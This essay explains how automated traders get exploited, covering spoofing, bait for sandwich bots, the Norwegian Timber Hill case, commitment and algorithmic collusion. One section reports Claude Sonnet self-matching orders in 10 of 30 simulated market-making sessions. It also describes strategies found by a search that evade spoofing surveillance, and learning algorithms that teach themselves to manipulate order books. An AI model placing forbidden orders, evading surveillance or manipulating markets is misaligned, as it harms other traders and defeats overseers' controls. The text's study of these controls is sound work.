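These results suggest that spoofing yields small, repeated gains. They support premise 2, but they also show how much the size of the gain depends on other traders continuing to trust the order book.

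### Looking for spoofable orders on a real exchange

In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a small neural network to predict how prices on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would move in the second after each new limit order. Orders affected the predicted price more when they were larger or closer to the best price. Bitcoin orders also shifted the predicted price of ether, another cryptocurrency, more reliably than ether orders shifted bitcoin's. A spoofer could therefore, in principle, place false orders in one market and trade in another.

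They then applied the model to 88 million bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024. For each order, they calculated whether a trader with a genuine $100 order on the other side would have gained, on average, by placing that order as a spoof. The trader would have gained from about 31% of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500.

This doesn't mean that 31% of large orders were spoofs. The data didn't identify traders or their intentions, and an honest order can have the same size and position as a profitable false one. A small gain was also enough for an order to count as profitable. Coinbase's fee for a market order was 0.05% at the assumed fee level, or five cents on $100, so the trader in the calculation could save only about five cents plus the spread by getting the genuine order to trade.

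None of the large suspicious orders was at the best price. Fabre and Challet take this as evidence that spoofers avoid that price, which would count against models based only on imbalance there, such as the one by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang. But this reasoning is partly circular, because their test subtracts the expected cost of the false order being filled and so tends not to flag orders at the best price, whether or not anyone is spoofing there. Stronger evidence comes from clusters of suspicious orders that appeared within a very short time. The orders in a cluster often had similar, round sizes, so they probably came from the same trader.

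### A ban that depends on intent

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing, which it describes as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to García Arenas, this explicit ban applies only to commodities markets. Elsewhere, authorities rely on broader rules against misleading other traders.

Intent to spoof is hard to prove because honest traders also cancel orders constantly. Wang, Hoang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and half of all orders lasted less than a second. Some economists have proposed charging a fee for each cancellation to make spoofing more expensive. Critics reply that the fee would also discourage the traders who keep the order book full, and could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

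In the best-known prosecution, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts in April 2015. The charges covered trading before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and quickly recovered. According to Wang and colleagues, Sarao allegedly used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission blamed him for significant order imbalances, but later research has cast doubt on whether he caused the crash.

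Sarao chose to deceive and used software to do it. The law is harder to apply if nobody made that choice.

### Algorithms that discover manipulation for themselves

In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) asked whether an algorithm would learn to manipulate a market without being instructed to. García Arenas's thesis gives the conditions under which it would.

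His model concerns a market maker, a trader who earns the spread by offering both to buy and to sell. She wants to make money but dislikes holding a large inventory, because its value could fall. She leaves the decisions to a learning algorithm whose only inputs are her inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The algorithm's available actions are ordinary steps, such as posting a limit order on one side of the book, and don't include manipulation.

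Suppose the algorithm holds too many shares while the book is sell-heavy, so a sell order would probably wait a long time. If the algorithm posts a large buy order, it may tilt the book and make its next sell order more likely to trade. The buy order might trade first, leaving it with even more shares, but it could then sell some of them quickly and earn the spread. An algorithm that maximizes long-run profit can therefore learn to place a large order on the side opposite the trade it wants before placing the order it wants filled.

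García Arenas counts this as spoofing only when the market maker would prefer the first order not to trade. When she would welcome a trade, he calls it another form of manipulation, although it misleads other traders in the same way. Both are more common when the market maker is more willing to hold inventory and less common when the spread is narrower. In an extension of the model, two market makers' algorithms could learn to coordinate their manipulation.

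In all six Nasdaq stocks, he found some range of inventory tolerance for which the best policy manipulates the order book. This does not show that any algorithm has traded this way. Within that range, an algorithm that finds the best policy will manipulate the book, but one that learns imperfectly may not. The result also assumes that other traders react to the algorithm's misleading orders as they do to genuine ones.

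Still, it could make a ban that depends on intent hard to apply. A firm could train an algorithm only to make money and control its inventory, yet end up with one that spoofs. A prosecutor would then have to show what the people who built or ran it knew and wanted. Testing the algorithm before use could help, and the conditions in the thesis would let a firm or regulator check in advance whether a particular market rewards manipulation.

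### Controls for trading agents

Nandi and colleagues tested controls of this kind on language models that traded in their simulator. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 two legitimate tasks, buying 40 lots cheaply and making a market while limiting inventory. The models traded in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each and made a decision every minute. Surveillance rules checked their orders for patterns that resembled spoofing and for self-matches, in which a trader's buy and sell orders trade with each other.

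Every alert was for a self-match. With no controls and no extra instructions, Sonnet caused a self-match in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. An automatic gate, which rejects forbidden orders before they reach the market, eliminated self-matches but also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of the gate's rejections came from a limit on how many price levels the model could use at once, not from self-matches.

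The researchers also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would escape detection, and it refused in all 240 rounds. This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict García Arenas. His result concerns algorithms that adjust their policies until they find what pays best, and these models weren't trained on their trading profits.

A simple automated search, which did adjust to results, found strategies that gained from misleading orders without triggering the surveillance rules. The researchers trained a second detector on examples of such strategies. It caught all 2,400 sessions in which they tested the search's strategies, but it also wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. The perfect detection rate is little evidence of how the detector would handle unfamiliar strategies, because it was trained on the same family of strategies that the search drew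 from.

Limiting the total size of a trader's waiting orders reduced the gains from spoofing even when the detectors missed the pattern. A limit of twice the usual number of shares at the best price cut the largest gains found in the searches by roughly 40%, and a limit equal to the usual number cut them by roughly 60% to 67%. These figures depend on the simulator's assumption that orders away from the best price move the market as much as orders at the best price, and the ABIDES test contradicts that assumption.

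### Is automation to blame?

Spoofing works on anyone who infers something from the order book. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, software carried out every policy, but the false orders misled only the traders that learned from the order book, so automation alone doesn't make a trader vulnerable. Human traders can be misled too. Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* (2016), a law firm's guide, lists algorithms as one group among the traders who buy when buy orders outnumber sell orders.

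Automation makes traders' reactions faster and more consistent. The sequence in the British case lasted 0.6 seconds, so a person watching a screen could hardly have reacted before it was over. That person would not have been tricked, but would also have been too slow to stop a program from responding to the false orders. Programs that react the same way each time also let a spoofer repeat a trick that worked once.

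Software can count large orders that vanish, just as a human trader might grow suspicious after seeing several. Wang and colleagues also designed trading policies that read the order book but either ignore the price levels where false orders usually appear or correct for the bias those orders cause. None of these studies exposed people and programs to the same spoof, so they can't show which would lose more. But they make it doubtful that a person could help by reviewing individual trades at this speed. People can contribute more to slower decisions, such as whether to keep a program running when many orders are disappearing, or whether to undo trades afterwards, as exchanges did with some of those from the flash crash.

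## Bait for trading bots, and whether tricking a program is fraud

Spoofers mislead trading programs with orders they hope nobody will fill. A trader who knows how a particular program responds can instead use genuine trades to get it to offer a bad price. Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, the two Norwegian day traders who probed Timber Hill's pricing program, made money this way, and their case reached Norway's Supreme Court. US prosecutors later brought a much larger case against two brothers who had set a trap for cryptocurrency bots. Both cases raised the question of whether it is a crime to trick a program that follows its rules exactly.

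### How genuine trades moved Timber Hill's prices

Timber Hill's program was a market maker in little-traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange, and it usually quoted prices all day. It raised both its buying and selling prices when someone bought from it, and lowered both when someone sold to it. Its weakness was that it did this regardless of how many shares changed hands.

In an invented example, the program offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 101, and it raises both prices by 1 krone after each sale it makes and lowers them by 1 krone after each purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101. He then buys ten shares at each of 102, 103, 104 and 105, which raises the program's buying price to 104. He sells it 1,000 shares at that price and the last 40 at 103. In total he pays 105,140 kroner and receives 108,120, a gain of 2,980. The four small purchases cost little, but each raised the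 price at which he could sell the first 1,000 shares.

Larsen and Veiby worked in the same three phases, according to the Supreme Court's judgment (Norges Høyesterett, *HR-2012-00919-A*, 2012). They also ran the method in reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales, and then buying the shares back more cheaply. They had to finish quickly, often within minutes, before another trader could disturb the pattern. It helped that these shares had few other buyers and sellers. The trades were real, and they sometimes lost money on them.

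The two men didn't know each other, and each had found the weakness by watching orders and trades, without needing a copy of the program. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age, a technology magazine. The case supports premise 1 for simple pricing rules. It is also unusually clear evidence for premise 2, because the profit came only from predicting the program's responses.

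### The size of the gains

News reports differ on how much the two traded and earned. Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm* gives police figures of more than 2,200 orders between March 2007 and March 2008, and profits of 250,000 kroner for Veiby and 160,000 for Larsen. The judgment is the better source. It describes 42 counts against Veiby, from 21 November 2007 to 31 March 2008, with a gross gain of 243,000 kroner. Larsen faced 30 counts, from 9 January to 14 March 2008, with a gross gain of 156,442 kroner. (The judgment calls the men B and A, but AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* names Larsen's lawyer, who represented A.)

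The police figure for orders could still be right, since each count covers a whole sequence of trades. But the police also called the orders "not real", which the court's findings contradict.

The gains average about 5,500 kroner per count, before brokers' fees. The gains could continue because the program repeated the same mistake for months. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the head of surveillance halted trading in one of the shares. Timber Hill eventually stopped the program from adjusting its prices in this way.

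A repair was therefore possible, but may not have been worth making sooner. Judge Webster, who wrote the main opinion, observed that a firm might reasonably accept some losses to traders who adapt to its program, because avoiding them could cost more. Similarly, the simulated traders kept reading the order book despite the spoofer.

Judge Tønder, who dissented, argued that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped trading this way. This gives premise 4 some support. But people at Timber Hill could also have spotted the problem by reviewing the program's results, without deciding any individual trade. Having people decide each trade could have stopped the losses too, but it would probably have been expensive for a firm that quoted prices all day.

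### Guilty by the wording, acquitted by an exception

Oslo District Court convicted both men on 12 October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days. It also confiscated 165,000 kroner from Veiby and 105,000 from Larsen, about two-thirds of their gross gains. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

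All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation. The ban covers trades that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure an artificial price. Larsen and Veiby made their small purchases to create a price swing, not because they wanted more shares. Since the ban is mainly about effects on the market, prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone had lied to Timber Hill or its program.

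The majority acquitted under an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish. Webster reached this result with doubt ("under tvil"). She gave weight to expert evidence that the market accepted such trading, the openness of the trades and the small potential for harm. She was also reluctant to make it a crime for investors to adapt to a pre-programmed trading pattern.

Tønder replied that the two men had created artificial prices solely to profit from them, and that they could have told the financial regulator if they had wanted to expose a flaw. He also questioned how harmless the trading was, since the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products.

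Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, who prosecuted the case in the Supreme Court, asked in a talk a month later whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other party is a robot. In his slides, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), he pointed to the need to assess each case, the majority's doubts and a new EU regulation. The acquittal was therefore a narrow precedent.

### Bait for sandwich bots

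Ethereum is a public ledger, used mainly for cryptocurrency, that many computers maintain together. New transactions usually wait in public view until a "validator", one of the participants who run the network, adds a batch of them to the ledger as a block. Sandwich bots watch the waiting transactions for large purchases. According to BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, such a bot buys the same token just before the large purchase goes through and sells it immediately afterwards at the higher price. The other buyer pays more because of the bot's purchase.

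Anyone can provoke this response by posting a large purchase. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno posted eight such purchases as lures, timed for when a validator they controlled was due to propose the next block. The bots responded by arranging to buy large amounts of rarely traded tokens first. The brothers then gave widely used block-building software an invalid signature, exploiting a flaw that let them see the bots' orders early and put together a different block.

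In that block, the bots' purchases remained, but the brothers' large sales replaced the lures. The purchases drove the price up, and the brothers sold their own tokens at the higher price. The bots' owners lost about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds and were left with almost worthless tokens.

Predicting the bots was only part of the scheme. It let the brothers induce other people's programs to commit $25 million to tokens that few people wanted. But if the block had gone ahead as the bots expected, the lures would have bought at the inflated price and the bots would have sold at a profit. The brothers needed the flaw to prevent that. The $25 million therefore overstates what a rival can earn from predictability alone, though the brothers would have had nothing to take without the bots' predictable orders.

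A trap in 2026 relied more heavily on a bot's own behavior. On 20 June, JaredFromSubway.eth, one of Ethereum's most active sandwich bots, lost about $7.5 million in cryptocurrency. Security firm Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* describes how an attacker created fake tokens and rigged markets that looked profitable. When the bot traded in them, it gave the attacker's programs permission to move its funds. The permissions stayed open, and the attacker later used them to empty the bot's holdings.

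The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend* reports that the attacker used 66 fake token contracts over several weeks. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* adds that the plot gave the bot small wins. Those wins would also have reassured anyone checking only whether the bot made money, so the kind of review that could have caught Timber Hill's problem might have missed this one.

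The loss supports premise 3 less strongly. If the bot had cancelled each permission after the trade that needed it, the attacker could not have used old permissions to take everything at the end. Cancelling permissions would have added a step to every trade, but it wouldn't have required the bot to hide or abandon its strategy.

### Did the bots rely on a lie?

US prosecutors charged the Peraire-Bueno brothers with wire fraud and related conspiracies in May 2024. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money by deception using electronic communications. In this case prosecutors had to prove a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the recipient's decision. This was difficult because the brothers had never spoken to the bots' owners. They had posted transactions, and the bots had reacted as designed.

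At the trial in October 2025, a prosecutor told jurors that the brothers had "planted a trade that looked like one thing from the outside" (Raymond, *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*, Reuters). The defense called the strategy legitimate in a very competitive market. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November. One juror later said the jury had struggled to find the right legal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

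The brothers then asked Clarke to acquit them, arguing that the evidence could not support a conviction. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes the 2026 hearing, where prosecutor Danielle Kudla argued that the brothers had designed nearly every step to trick the bots. The bots' owners had testified that they would not have let their programs make the trades if they had known what would follow. On this view, a program acts on its owner's behalf, so a person who deceives the program deceives the owner.

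The defense replied that the brothers, in sending a lure, made no promise about where it would appear in a block. The brothers also had not agreed to any terms of service. Kudla said such terms were irrelevant, and noted that, according to its published specifications, the block-building software was designed to stop validators from altering blocks.

Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, sets out her reasons. The lures came with no promise to the sandwich traders of a place in any particular block, and they went through on the ledger less than a minute later. BTC-ECHO reports that she also said nobody who posts a transaction publicly is agreeing to be the victim of a sandwich attack. The bots' owners had counted on the lures staying in place, but the brothers had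 not told them the lures would.

She also rejected the argument based on the invalid signature, because prosecutors had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block. It might equally have been a commitment to either publish one or pay a penalty. According to BTC-ECHO, she also found that the software receiving the signature had not checked the false parts, so they could not have affected what it did.

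Clarke relied on a 2025 ruling about Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 manipulated Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading platform, and withdrew more than $100 million. A jury convicted him, but Judge Arun Subramanian set aside the wire fraud conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he made a materially false representation. Eisenberg had taken advantage of the platform's design, and the platform had no terms forbidding what he did. Prosecutors have appealed.

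Both rulings leave open the possibility that a program can be defrauded. Clarke's main finding was that the lures contained no false statement, so she didn't have to decide whether a bot could rely on one. Her reasoning about the signature suggests that the outcome might differ if a program reads a false statement and acts on it. For example, an applicant who entered a false income into an automated loan system would be making a specific claim that the system uses to decide. A lure only prompts a sandwich bot to predict what will happen next and trade on that prediction for its owner's profit.

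### Weaker legal protection on open networks

Clarke contrasted the lures with spoofing. According to Steptoe, she reasoned that a spoofer can make a material misrepresentation because regulated markets ban spoofing. Where traders are entitled to assume that orders are genuine, an order can misrepresent supply or demand. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes her describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

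The owner of a trading program may therefore have less legal protection on an open network than on a regulated exchange, even if a rival tricks the program in a similar way. This strengthens premise 2 on open networks, because the threat of punishment reduces the rival's expected gain by less. The network did exclude the brothers' validator and fine it about one ether, the network's currency, but that was worth only roughly $2,000 at the time, which is trivial compared with $25 million.

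The difference between the two settings is still far from absolute. Timber Hill traded on a regulated exchange, yet the men who exploited its program were acquitted. However, all five Norwegian judges found that the trades met the wording of the ban, and the exchange had noticed the pattern and stopped trading in one share. In the Ethereum case, prosecutors failed to prove an essential element of the crime they had charged. Clarke ruled only on the charges before her and left open whether the brothers had committed another crime. Clearer terms of use might also have changed the result.

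For now, owners of bots on open networks must rely heavily on technical protection. BTC-ECHO reports that operators of block-building software have tightened their checks since 2023. Ordinary traders can avoid sandwich bots by using private services that send transactions directly to those who assemble blocks. This keeps the transactions out of public view, but traders must trust a few companies with information that would be valuable to a rival.

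## When being predictable helps: commitment and tacit collusion

The owners of the Ethereum bots lost money because other people knew how their programs would respond. Such knowledge can also deter people, as when a burglar who knows that an alarm will call the police picks another house. The main objection to premise 2 is that, outside zero-sum games, the most profitable reply for a rival who correctly predicts an automated actor may be the one the actor wanted.

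### Commitment and the game of chicken

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, as long as the other side learns of it in time to react. Schelling asked who backs up when two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. If one truck has no reverse gear and both drivers know it, the other driver has to back up.

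The game of chicken is a numerical example of this. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each cell below lists the actor's payoff first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Actor swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Actor goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Two equally predictable policies can give the actor different payoffs. If the opponent knows that the actor never swerves, the opponent gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so the opponent swerves and the actor gets 1. If the opponent knows that the actor always swerves, the opponent gets 0 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so the opponent goes straight and the actor gets −1.

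The actor doesn't have to be certain to go straight. If the actor swerves with probability $p$, the opponent does better by going straight only when

$$p - 10(1-p) > -(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.9.$$

An opponent who believes the actor has even an 11% chance of going straight will therefore swerve. A small chance that the actor will be reckless can protect it almost as well as a firm commitment.

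Schelling also pointed out that a negotiator can commit by sending an agent who has no authority to change the instructions. A program can play this role, but only if the opponent knows the rule and believes that the owner won't rewrite it or switch the program off. Human discretion weakens the commitment, because if a person can take the wheel, the opponent may keep going in the hope that the person will swerve. Commitment is also dangerous when both sides attempt it at once, since two drivers who can't swerve will crash.

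### Cars that always yield

A self-driving car is closer to the driver who always swerves. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study who gives way at crosswalks. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in the model gives way to a car with a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving one, confident that it will obey the law and won't be drunk or distracted.

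Pedestrians know that human drivers don't want to hit them either. But according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, they also know that any given driver could be distracted, drunk or a sociopath. Suppose a pedestrian gains $b$ by not having to wait, loses $L$ if the car hits them, and thinks the car will fail to stop with probability $q$. Crossing is worthwhile only if

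$$q < \frac{b}{b + L}.$$

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian should cross only when the risk is below about one in a million. A human driver who fails to stop once in 10,000 times is far too dangerous to cross in front of, but pedestrians can cross in front of a car they believe will always stop.

Human unpredictability helps the driver here, as premise 4 would suggest, but it comes from human failings rather than judgment. A manufacturer could easily program a car to fail to stop once in 10,000 times, but no regulator or customer should accept it. Premise 3 therefore holds, unusually, because the disguise is unacceptable rather than technically difficult. An operator could instead have its cars creep forward or move into gaps more assertively. This might persuade some people to wait, but a pedestrian who is sure the car will eventually stop still has no reason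 to.

Pedestrians can exploit the policy only if they can recognise the cars that follow it. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people may hesitate while they can't tell which cars have human drivers. A few human drivers could therefore be enough to protect the automated cars. If one car in ten has a driver who fails to stop once in 10,000 times, the average risk is one in 100,000, which is ten times the pedestrian's limit in the example.

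Pedestrians gain partly by delaying passengers. Millard-Ball compares the ride to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds, and suggests that the delays could put people off buying self-driving cars. Scientific American notes that pedestrians might cross even where they don't have the right of way. They would need no equipment, unlike an attacker who feeds false signals to a car's sensors.

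Cities could respond by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and penalising jaywalkers more often, or they could give more streets to pedestrians. This analysis rests on a model rather than on observations of pedestrians, and the model assumes that pedestrians trust the cars completely. Real pedestrians may be more cautious, particularly if they have heard of cars failing to stop.

### How a known response can keep prices high

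Sellers face a similar problem when they decide whether to undercut each other. Suppose two shops stock the same item, which costs them nothing, and one customer a day buys from whichever is cheaper. If both charge 10, each gets the sale half the time and earns 5 a day on average. A shop that cuts its price to 9 gets every sale and earns 9 a day. But if the other shop responds by charging 2, the lowest price allowed, and both then keep charging 2, each earns only 1 a day on average.

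The cut therefore gains 4 on the first day and loses 4 on every day after that. A shop that expects to trade for at least three days should leave its price alone, if it can predict the other shop's response. If it thinks the other shop may not notice or react, it might risk the cut.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level in this way, without agreement or communication. Each shop benefits from being predictable, while customers pay higher prices. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion is usually legal.

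Software could make such responses easier to foresee. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites Salcedo's theoretical argument that well-designed pricing algorithms will inevitably collude if each can periodically read the other's code and stays unchanged while the other reads and responds to it. The paper calls the result's practical relevance controversial because it depends so heavily on these assumptions.

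### Programs that learn to charge more

Calvano and colleagues asked whether simple learning programs would arrive at high prices without reading each other's code. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the program updates one entry:

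$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the program gives new results, and $\delta$ sets how much it values future profit. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes tries one at random. In these experiments, the random trials became rarer over time.

Two such programs sold similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same time. Each chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit. Each program saw only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in each program's table. Each session ran until neither program had changed its policy for 100,000 periods, and there were 1,000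 sessions for each combination of settings.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. It averaged 85% in the main experiment but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, groups of three people rarely colluded tacitly and groups of four almost never did, though Calvano and colleagues note that some later groups of people did about as well as the programs.

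To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its own policy. The other program typically responded by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually and usually returned to their starting levels within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

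Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment, followed by forgiveness. To support this, they found that the profit gain fell to 16% when the programs put little weight on the future, and was also modest when the programs couldn't remember past prices. After some small forced cuts, both programs cut their prices even further, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back. They also concluded that a rival, however clever, would have very little scope to exploit the trained programs. If so, these programs would be clear counterexamples to premise 2.

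### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software. Prices didn't change at stations with no local competitor.

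The comparison with monopolies suggests that the software weakened competition between the two stations. If it had raised margins just by estimating demand better, the stations without competitors should have benefited too.

It doesn't show that the stations used anything like Q-learning, or that they learned to punish price cuts. Bichler and colleagues say there is little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. They also describe a British case in which online poster sellers used simple pricing software to carry out an explicit cartel agreement on Amazon. So high prices and pricing software can occur together for different reasons.

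### Punishment or incomplete learning?

Two sellers might also keep their prices high because neither has discovered that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this can happen with Q-learning. Suppose every entry in both programs' Q-tables starts at zero. The first price that earns a profit then has a higher estimated value than any price the program hasn't tried. If both programs happen to keep choosing a high price until their random trials end, they will keep charging it without ever having tried to undercut each other.

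The same process can lock in the competitive price, so luck in the early trials helps decide the outcome. But the proof doesn't rule out real punishment. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that produce a "grim trigger" policy, which charges a high price until someone undercuts it and then charges a low price forever. If both sellers value the future enough, neither can gain by departing from it.

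High prices can arise even when sellers ignore their rivals. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand using only their own prices and sales. When rivals' prices happen to move in the same direction, a seller that cuts its price gains fewer customers than if it had cut alone. It therefore underestimates how much its customers care about price, and charges too much. This mechanism works without punishment, and these sellers couldn't punish a specific rival because they don't look at rivals' prices.

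If incomplete learning fully explained high prices, they should disappear when programs keep experimenting. Bichler and colleagues cite simulations in which they do, given enough experimentation. However, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, found conditions in which programs that never stop experimenting still cooperate most of the time. They examine a cooperative policy called "win-stay, lose-shift", under which two players cooperate if they made the same choice in the previous round and defect if they made different choices. The policy punishes a defector but quickly returns to cooperation. The study uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has only two options, so the result may not carry over to sellers with many possible prices.

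### Testing the punishment on frozen programs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market as Calvano and colleagues, then froze them. Their collusion index uses prices instead of profits, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.67.

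The researchers first reproduced the earlier result. After a forced one-period cut, the other program lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other responded with a similar price drop in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices, or repeating cycle of prices, from every one of the 225 possible situations. Those pairs would have returned after any disturbance, so the return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of a rule for dealing with cheats.

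The researchers then calculated the best response to each frozen program. Unlike a forced price cut, the best response can depart from the usual prices repeatedly and exploit the program's predictable reactions. It earned 17.5% more on average than the program's training partner did. This contradicts the earlier claim that there was little left to exploit and supports premise 2.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs' final policies fell short of the best available profit by only 0.2% on average in the situations that normally arose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that figure covers only single departures from the usual policy, although the earlier paper describes its benchmark as a full best response. Part of the difference comes from training, since the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained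 five pairs using the earlier study's stopping rule. Five pairs are too few to settle the matter. The audit also doesn't report how much the frozen programs would lose, which can differ from the rival's gain in a game like this.

The programs did much worse with unfamiliar opponents.

| Opponent | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Its own training partner | 0.67 |
| Nine scripted policies | 0.155 |
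| Programs from other training runs | 0.134 |

One scripted opponent always charged the monopoly price, and another followed a grim trigger policy. The grim trigger opponent would have kept its price high as long as the trained program left its own price unchanged, but 77% of the trained programs undercut it within four periods and never returned to high prices.

A new rival therefore can't treat a high price that the trained program learned with another partner as a commitment. The program is predictable, but its responses don't give the new rival a reason to cooperate. The rival can study the program to look for a profitable response. If it doesn't, both will probably end up near the competitive price.

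This matters in practice because it is impractical for firms to train such programs on live customers. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average at mid-range settings, which would take about 16 years at that pace. A firm would therefore have to train its program in simulation, and the first real rival the program faced would be one it had not trained against.

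Programs that keep learning can recover some of the lost coordination. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions with learning switched on, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If prices changed every ten minutes, even 10,000 periods would take about ten weeks. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite an earlier study in which collusion survived a change of partner when each program could observe only its own last price. Whether collusion survives a change of partner may therefore depend on what a program observes.

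### Pricing rules that people design

Many online sellers use human-written rules, such as "match the lowest competitor", which can express a commitment more clearly than a table of learned values. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 483 pairs of people designed such rules. The market resembled the earlier two-shop example. Prices ran from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each period.

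Participants chose a starting price and decided how their rule would respond after winning or losing a sale. The rules then competed for 50 periods, taking turns to change their prices, and the participants couldn't intervene. Each pair played five such games and could redesign their rules between games.

Any price from 2 to 10 can last if both sellers choose suitable rules. One way to sustain a price of 10 is to keep the price after winning a sale and match the rival's price after losing one. Against this rule, a seller who cuts to 9 and stays there earns 4 extra once, then 0.5 less on average in every later period, because the two sellers now share the sales at 9 instead of 10. The seller can't save the cut for the last period, because the rules can't refer to the period number.

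Without any help, the pairs reached an average price of 3.43. A short warning about price wars raised this to about 4.13. The average was about 5.28 when the researchers recommended starting at a price of 10 and then copying the rival's last price (a tit-for-tat rule), and provided a button to select this rule. Access to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference.

The button worked partly because it helped both members of a pair choose compatible rules. The researchers also replayed the participants' first rules against rules by people who had received no help. In these matches, the button group's rules raised the average price by 0.63, compared with 1.85 in the original pairs. So much of the benefit depended on both members receiving the same recommendation, but some remained when the rival had received no help. Unlike the Q-learning programs, a tit-for-tat rule responds to any rival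 in a way the rival can easily understand.

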